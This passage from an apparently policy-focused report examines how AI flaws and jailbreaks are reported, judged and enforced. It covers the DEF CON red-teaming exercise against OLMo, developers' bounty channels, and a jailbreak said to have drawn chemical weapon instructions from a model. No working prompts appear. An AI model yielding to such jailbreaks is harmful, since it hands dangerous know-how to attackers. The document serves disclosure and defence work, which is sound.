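| The developer changes a filter or the model's standing instructions | The safeguards, as customers get them |
| A customer connects a new tool or source of data | Attacks that arrive through it or misuse it |
| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | That attack, on every similar product |
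| The developer fixes a reported flaw | The original attack and new variations on it |

A full test after every small update would cost too much, but a developer could automatically rerun known attacks and bring in human testers at set intervals or whenever the results got worse. If 20 of 1,000 attempts succeeded before an update and 40 of 1,000 succeeded after it, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the increase.

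### What software companies do

Software companies have dealt with flaws in released products for decades. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed period, traditionally a few months. This gives the company time to fix the flaw but prevents it from suppressing the finding indefinitely. If the flaw affects several companies, the researcher can go to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has done this work since 1988. It contacts the affected companies, helps arrange the fixes and publishes a warning once they are out.

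Publicly known software flaws usually have a shared identifier, called a CVE number. A hospital that reads a warning can use the number to check whether its software has the flaw. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay researchers for useful reports. Platforms such as Bugcrowd track each researcher's record, so companies can give more attention to people whose earlier reports were good.

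Researchers need legal protection too, because testing a system without permission can look like attacking it. A "safe harbour" is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. McGregor and colleagues write that hackers and companies took decades to develop a productive relationship. They want AI researchers to have safe harbour even where a developer has no reporting programme.

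In software, more bug bounty programmes now require researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements, which can keep a flaw secret long after the company has fixed it. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

### Why AI flaws are harder to handle

An AI developer can block a particular jailbreak, but often not every variation on it, so it is hard to say when the agreed period of secrecy should end. It could end when the attack's success rate falls below a set figure in a new test, with a final deadline of a few months. Without the deadline, a developer could keep a flaw secret forever by never fully fixing it. After the deadline, the researcher might publish a general description and leave out the working prompts.

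Rewording a jailbreak also makes it hard to assign shared identifiers. Two jailbreaks that look different may exploit the same weakness, and there is no agreed way to decide whether they should get one identifier or two.

The same jailbreak may work on models from several developers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases, and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. A researcher who wants to warn every developer therefore has to fill in a separate form for each, with between 7 and 53 fields, and one who gives up after the first form leaves the other developers' customers exposed. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

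If an image model produces sexual images of children, a researcher who saves one as evidence to show the developer may be breaking the law. Only one of the 12 systems had guidance on this.

### What counts as a flaw?

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw very broadly, as conditions or behaviour that let a system violate a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The policy can be explicit or implicit, and nobody needs to have been harmed. They had taken a similarly broad view in a 2025 proposal on reporting AI flaws. A broad definition keeps reports from falling between one channel for security bugs and another for harmful content, but somebody then has to sort them.

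The DEF CON exercise shows how much work it can take to sort reports. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports, and a panel of judges awarded $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Participants had to show that OLMo didn't perform as its documentation claimed, and the organisers had deliberately filled that documentation with claims the model couldn't meet. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because a report gave an example of a known kind of failure without evidence of a systematic problem.

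The judges had good reason to make this distinction. Suppose a filter's documented miss rate for harmful requests is 1%. Someone who tries 100 requests has a 63% chance of finding at least one miss, so finding one doesn't contradict the documentation. But if a particular way of disguising requests works 20 times out of 50, the documentation is clearly wrong about disguised requests. However, an attacker may need only one answer, so a single failure on a sufficiently dangerous question should still count.

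On the first day the judges began paying $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. They soon stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, because participants could mass-produce them. This frustrated one security engineer, as had the judges' initial refusal of his single examples. But the small awards had encouraged him to continue, and after several conversations with the judges he learned to test his attacks more systematically and earned $2,350. His experience suggests that researchers will do the extra work if someone explains what a good report needs.

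Another participant got OLMo to give legal advice, some of it wrong. The documentation seemed to allow this, so the judges changed the documentation to say that OLMo wasn't suitable for legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expect the change to protect responsible users. But the model would presumably still give bad legal advice to anyone who hadn't read the documentation. A regulator that accepted such corrections as repairs would encourage developers to promise less instead of fixing the model.

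### What happens to reports now

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how leading developers handled reports of jailbreaks in August 2026. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

| Developer | How a researcher can report a jailbreak | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A bounty for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Researchers must apply and sign an NDA |
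| Anthropic | A similar bounty, and an open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | The bounty requires an NDA, and the open channel doesn't pay |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form in the product | No way to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI | An email address | No promise of a reply |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | The programme excludes jailbreaks |

Google does slightly better than this suggests. Longpre and colleagues found that its bounty programme accepts reports of three of the four types of prompt attack it defines. The programme sends reports of harmful content elsewhere.

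In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request. He included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply.

The NDAs at OpenAI and Anthropic cover findings indefinitely, and Anthropic's includes jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher may not be free to warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. Both companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and the Code usually limits delays in publishing independent evaluators' findings to 30 business days. The companies could argue that bounty participants don't count as independent evaluators under the Code. The European Commission should settle whether they do, because otherwise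 a company could avoid the limit by sending researchers to its bounty programme.

Developers also grade the severity of reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Gleave says that even though his organisation has personal contacts at the companies, they dispute its ratings and don't guarantee to act. These accounts come from two people who want developers to change. They show that a serious report can go unanswered, but nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

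### The developers' side

Developers have a reasonable case for some secrecy, because anyone who reads a working jailbreak for weapons questions can use it until the developer responds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs reduce this risk, but they object to secrecy that continues after the fix.

Google argues that problems with a model's content need long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both could be right, since a developer might quickly block one class while the underlying weakness remained. But the possibility of a quick, partial fix is enough reason to accept reports of these problems.

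Workload is a stronger objection. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each DEF CON report to a small scientific peer review, and in several cases participants' data contradicted their own arguments. A developer with millions of users could receive far more reports, some of which need a chemist or a lawyer to assess. Developers also want each report to give the exact model version and how and where the researcher accessed it, but researchers want a short form.

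Fear of liability may also discourage developers from answering flaw reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's records of known risks could later help people who sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this might explain why some reports go unanswered, but they have no direct evidence. A law could remove the incentive to ignore reports by treating a company more harshly for ignoring one than for investigating and recording it.

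Some developers have begun to cooperate. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to write a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, which Anthropic then published. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also advised on FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey. A researcher fills in one form, which may require as few as six answers, and can send the report to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. The tool doesn't store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

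Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and set up an independent clearing house. It would grade reports by a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies, and publish how long each model's flaws took to fix. Leaders and experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second-highest priority in AI security. A clearing house would need to keep dangerous details safe, and the developers who fund its bounties shouldn't control its grading. The clearing house also couldn't force a developer to fix a flaw.

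### What makes enforcement work?

Mitch and colleagues examined how seven American systems enforce security rules. The systems cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear plants, classified information, defence contractors' data, health records and payment cards. They found that a working system needs four elements, and that neglecting any of them tends to leave gaps:

- **Leadership and capacity.** The US health department had only 60 investigators at one point, for a privacy law that covers more than a million organisations.
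- **Security requirements.** The government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.
- **Checks on compliance.** Some scanning tools for the payment card industry missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still got certificates.
- **Enforcement.** The electricity industry's reliability rules were voluntary at first and some companies didn't follow them fully. Congress made it possible to penalise them in 2005.

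Regulators usually gave a company a list of problems and a deadline to fix them. They rarely imposed fines or revoked licences, and did so only for serious or repeated violations.

The study then sets out four options for AI and rates them:

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in keeping industry's burden low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Low |
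| Authorisation to sell AI to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements. Mitch and colleagues say there was too little public data on companies' security to conclude firmly which approach works best. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. The ranking for security is plausible, but a strict law with 60 investigators might easily do worse than a well-run industry scheme.

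Under the strictest option, a developer would have to report a significant security incident within 72 hours. After finding a violation, the regulator might allow 30 days to correct a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. A developer that still didn't comply could face a fine of $10 million plus $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2% of its yearly revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the fine would reach its $400 million limit after 78 days. A rich company competing closely with rivals might decide to pay, so the regulator's power to suspend training or release could matter more than the fine.

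This option is mainly about protecting models from theft and tampering. A researcher's report of a jailbreak that nobody has yet misused might not count as a security incident. An AI law would need to cover such reports explicitly and set a deadline for answering them.

### When companies vouch for themselves

Governments can also enforce rules as customers. The US Defense Department made cybersecurity a condition of its contracts, and at first let suppliers vouch for their own compliance. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how badly this worked. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they didn't meet some of the most basic requirements. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70% claimed to comply, but only 13% met the minimum. Audits of another 117 suppliers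 that year found hundreds of unmet requirements.

The department proposed independent checks before it awarded any contract, and suppliers objected to the cost and bureaucracy. One critic, Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, argued that private auditors shouldn't decide who may bid for government work. The department then cut the number of suppliers that would need an audit from about 221,000 to 78,000. It estimated that an audit and certificate would cost a company about $37,000 a year, compared with $14,300 for a self-assessment. Across 80,000 companies, the difference is $1.8 billion a year.

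Schoemaker concludes that the government should audit only the riskier AI systems and make the final decision itself, with private auditors collecting the evidence. The government already uses this arrangement for cloud computing services. Schoemaker is concerned about cost, but this concern applies less to frontier models because few companies make them. Even if an audit cost $5 million, auditing 20 developers would cost $100 million.

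Procurement rules are easier to pass than new laws, but they only bind companies that want government contracts. An AI developer that earns most of its money elsewhere could refuse the terms. The government also needs staff who understand the rules. The Defense Department's cybersecurity requirements became compulsory in 2017, but the department didn't formally require its staff to train for them until 2020.

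### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to demand information about general-purpose AI models, evaluate them and require developers to reduce risks. It can also restrict access to a model and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of the riskiest models must report serious incidents to the authorities.

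The Commission sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered safety and security, including independent evaluation and how developers monitor models after release. The other covered copyright and training data. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but the Commission didn't name them. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the copyright requests alone, so it isn't clear how many were asked about safety.

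Arab 48 notes that receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. If the company's answers are insufficient, the Commission can test the model itself. In September it was still building secure facilities for this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those are ready, the Commission may have to rely heavily on what developers tell it.

On 11 September, when asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies. None of these accounts mentions a fine, a restriction or a completed test of a model.

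Recalling an AI model could be much quicker than Fiat Chrysler's recall of about 1.4 million vehicles, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone at once. But businesses that depend on the model would lose it immediately, even if the flaw doesn't affect them. Before ordering a recall, the Commission could order the developer to disable a particular tool or tighten a filter. A recall would be much less effective for an open model, because people could keep using copies they had already downloaded. This gives the Commission a good reason to test the most capable open models before release, since the EU's rules can apply to them too.

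### Faster action in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law for general-purpose models, and its federal agreements on testing are voluntary. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. Yet the American government acted against Fable 5 within days, while the European Commission sent letters in the first weeks after it gained its new powers.

A developer in Europe can read which powers the Commission has and what steps it must follow, but the American government hasn't published the rules of its testing framework. Companies that don't know which flaws will lead to a shutdown might become less willing to report them. Speed is valuable when a jailbreak is already in use, so a published rule could let the government suspend a model immediately in an emergency, and require officials to explain the decision and review it within a few weeks.

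The Fable 5 case may also have improved the reporting of flaws. Anthropic afterwards opened its channel for cyber jailbreaks, which requires no NDA and lets researchers warn other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains why this channel is so much more open than Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks. Another possible reason is that details of a biological weapons jailbreak are more dangerous to circulate. That would justify keeping the prompts secret, but not stopping a researcher from warning another developer.

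Researchers' reports don't automatically reach regulators on either side of the Atlantic. FLARE-AI, for example, doesn't prepare submissions for the EU's AI Office, although some of the organisations that receive its reports can pass them on. Regulators could require developers to acknowledge a serious report within a few days, and let researchers send them the report if the developer misses the deadline for a fix. An NDA shouldn't prevent researchers from doing so.
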